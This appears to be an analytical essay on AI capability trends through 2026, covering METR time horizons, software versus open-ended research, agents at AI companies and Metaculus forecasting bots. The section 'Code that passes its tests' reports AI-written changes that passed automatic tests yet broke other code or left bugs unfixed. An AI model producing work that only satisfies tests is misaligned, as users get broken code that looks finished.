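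When the research is new, the judge has to recognise partial progress without a list from a finished paper. Models don't yet seem to do this as well as people. In one of METR's November tests, models scored philosophical arguments and, according to Newsroom America, did worse than humans. This is a reason to be cautious about using models to judge conceptual work, though a judge that is worse than an expert could still be good enough for some training.

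A new method could also cause a jump, as reasoning models did in 2024. But greatly scaling up a known method can have a less dramatic effect. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that a big increase in reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress in 2025. Greenblatt thought METR's *time horizon*, the length of task (in hours of human work) that a model completes half the time, might reach eight hours by August. It didn't, and progress came without any very large jumps. The horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run.

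A steady trend like this can still surprise experts. In January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessed that the best model would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The Opus 4.6 estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software tasks in the test that would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. Faisal reports that by November the best models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months.

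These causes would look different in the data. If the pass mark alone causes the apparent jump, partial-credit scores should rise smoothly through it. If a judge has become good enough to train with, progress should speed up in its field after developers start using it, with little effect on other fields. A new method might break the trend even in partial-credit scores, and on many tasks at once.

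### Why software pulled so far ahead

By early 2026, models were improving at very different rates on different kinds of work. In the Redwood Research post, Greenblatt compared METR's tasks with software projects that take little effort or money to check and don't need new ideas. Time horizons seemed to be about 20 times as long on these projects, compared with an earlier expectation of about four times, and Greenblatt considered a factor well above 100 plausible. For Opus 4.6, a factor of 20 would mean a time horizon of 240 hours, or six working weeks.

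Greenblatt says the gap exists because developers can train on such tasks automatically and because the model can check its own work as it goes. The model writes tests, runs them, fixes what fails and repeats this for as long as the budget allows, so a bad decision seldom ruins the project. In two very large software projects, Greenblatt's agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work, even though they often chose poor priorities and tended to stop too early.

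Self-checking seems to matter more than training. Greenblatt distinguishes tasks that a model can check itself, tasks that developers can check but the model can't easily check while working, and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. Performance drops most between the first kind and the second. If self-checking does matter more, better training on open-ended tasks might close only a small part of the 20-fold gap. Models would also need a way to notice partway through a project that their work was going wrong.

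Another explanation is that long software projects are collections of short ones. Cotra compares them to a hundred-question arithmetic test, which takes a child most of an hour but never requires more than thirty seconds of thought at a time. Fixing one bug is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the last, but a project that takes a team several years nearly always divides into smaller pieces. If an agent can reliably do two weeks of work, a group of them might complete projects of almost any size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

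A commenter on Greenblatt's post made the same point by proposing a different measure, which is how long each person would need to work on a project for it to succeed if an unlimited number of people could each work for a fixed time and then leave. Many of Greenblatt's examples might need only a few days or a week per person. For instance, someone rebuilding an existing program can pick one failing test, look at how the original handles that case and fix the new version without understanding everything else. The commenter thinks the horizons are so long mainly because this kind of work is easy to hand over, and wouldn't expect equally impressive results on work that isn't.

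Greenblatt broadly agreed, but said that models with a short horizon on this measure could still have large effects. An agent that needs its work split into one-week pieces could greatly speed up research if there are enough pieces. Models may also become unusually good at working this way, because they can read another agent's notes and pick up a project very quickly.

The explanation matters for open-ended work. If training made the difference, developers might repeat the success in other fields once they have good enough judges. If the difference comes from how easily the work divides, progress on choosing research directions should lag for longer, since someone has to understand a whole project to see that it isn't worth doing. Hard mathematics is a partial counterexample. Cotra's tentative example of an undividable task was a mathematician struggling with one conjecture for a year, but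 de Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that models now solve important open problems. Models may have found ways to divide those problems too, and mathematics has the advantage that proofs can be checked.

### Code that passes its tests

The commenter also predicted that a huge team working from tests would write poor code wherever the tests didn't reach. There is good evidence that models do this on small tasks. In March 2026, METR had four maintainers of widely used open-source programs review 296 AI-written changes. Five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 wrote the changes to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a version of the bug-fixing test. The reviewers didn't know which changes came from a person.

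Roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests were not good enough to accept, even after adjusting for the reviewers' inconsistency. Reviewers accepted only 68% of a set of human changes that the same projects had adopted years before, so METR counted 68% as a perfect score. The models' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower with human reviewers than with automatic tests. Some rejected changes were only untidy, but others broke other code or didn't fix the bug.

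The human scores also seemed to be rising about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones. That finding is weak, because the difference shrank to about 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that were the best available at release.

Counting only acceptable changes hides some of the progress between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus. The share of acceptable changes hardly moved, but many attempts that would have failed the automatic tests with the older model now passed them and fell short only on code quality.

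Better elicitation might fix much of this. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the change after a review. METR thinks better prompting could probably fix many of the remaining problems, and it does not claim that the models lack the ability. So the study is good evidence that automatic scores overstate how useful models are in practice, but much weaker evidence about what they could do at their best.

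Performance is just as uneven inside AI companies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which could carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still judged which ideas and results to pursue. In November, OpenAI published figures, reported in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), in which agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running finished models. Difficult programming can therefore be harder for agents than some routine research tasks.

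Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. Faisal gives the real-task figures as about 16 and 9 minutes. The comparison depends on extrapolation, and employees may give agents harder work as the agents improve. In March, Greenblatt had estimated that the gap between METR's tasks and typical work inside AI companies was only two or three times, using a 50% success rate. In both comparisons, agents can handle longer tasks in tidy tests than in real work, but the estimates of how much longer differ widely.

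### Forecasting caught up

Forecasting is a useful contrast because it calls for judgment and nobody can check a forecast on the day it is made. The platform Metaculus runs tournaments between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots. It scores the bots by comparing the probabilities the two teams gave to the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave the right answer to a yes-or-no question a 61% chance and the bots gave it 50%, the bots' score would be about −20.

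| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead shrank from 20 points to 0.26 in about a year. The final difference is far too small to distinguish from luck. The narrowing was not luck, since the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The interval ran from about −29 to −11 in the second quarter of 2025 and from about −5 to 2 in spring 2026.

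This apparent jump could have been gradual, since no results against the professionals are available for the months between those two seasons. The earlier scores are also noisy, and Metaculus notes that the bots' true level could have been −15 throughout the first four seasons. Bots' rankings barely moved in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the public. The best of Metaculus's own bots ranked 37th of 51 regular forecasters in summer 2025, 23rd of 42 that autumn and 33rd of 54 the next spring, according to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*.

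Elicitation may partly explain the difference. Metaculus's own bots run different models with a news search and nearly the same simple prompt. One of them won the bot tournament in the first quarter of 2025, and another came second in the next. In spring 2026, none reached the top ten, although they included versions using GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The winner, an outside bot, ran several kinds of research in parallel and combined the results of multiple runs. Metaculus does not claim that these features explain its success, and the outside bots may have spent more on computation. Still, bots with elaborate scaffolding outperformed recent models with a plain prompt, which suggests that the plain prompt left some forecasting ability unused.

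It is too early to say that bots have matched the best people. In the summer results, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Researchers at ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, concluded in July 2026 that models had likely reached parity with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disagrees, partly because bots can follow market prices when markets overreact, and adds that tournament questions are all short-term. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. De Neufville, who has worked with an AI forecasting company, thought in 2025 that models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters and now thinks they are close.

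Even so, a model's judgment can evidently improve a great deal on questions that nobody can settle in advance. But forecasting has advantages that research planning lacks. Every forecasting question eventually gets an answer, and developers can test their methods on many old ones. A forecast is also a number, so averaging several mediocre forecasts can produce a good one. If taste transfers poorly between fields, better forecasting is only weak evidence of hidden research judgment.

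### Telling hidden progress from none

Direct comparisons between models can reveal progress long before any of them is good enough to use. Suppose the quality of each model's research plans follows a bell curve, and each new model's average is half a standard deviation above the last. Suppose also that experts would use only plans at least three standard deviations above the first model's average.

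| Model | How often its plan beats the previous model's | Usable plans | Chance of a usable plan in three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Third | 64% | 2% | 7% |
| Fifth | 64% | 16% | 40% |
| Seventh | 64% | 50% | 88% |

Someone who tried three plans from each model would probably see nothing useful from the first few models, then find that models had suddenly become good at research. Experts who compared the plans in pairs, without knowing which model wrote which, would see newer models' plans win by the same margin each time. About a hundred pairs would usually be enough to distinguish this advantage from the roughly even split expected if there were no progress. The plans would need to be similar in length and polish.

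Following Snell and colleagues, researchers could also test for this by fine-tuning each successive model on the same small set of expert choices between research plans. If later models learned more from this training but did no better when simply prompted, their judgment would be improving in a way that prompting alone didn't reveal.

A more direct test would be to ask models which of two proposed experiments will work better, then run both. This would measure a small part of research taste as forecasting skill, and small-scale experiments would give results in days or weeks. It would also show whether the models' recent success at predicting public events carries over to research.

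Recording why each attempt failed would also help. If one model's plans fail because the experiments make no sense, and the next model's fail because the sample is too small, the models are getting closer to success. If several generations run increasingly good experiments but keep abandoning good ideas after weak early results, as the agents tested by Kirgis and colleagues did, the average may be rising without improvement on the requirement that matters. METR's evaluation-design task could show which is happening fairly soon. If later models produce designs that METR's staff use, the rise from "clearly below the bar" was an early sign of success. If they stay at "borderline" while their other skills improve, something more specific is holding them back.
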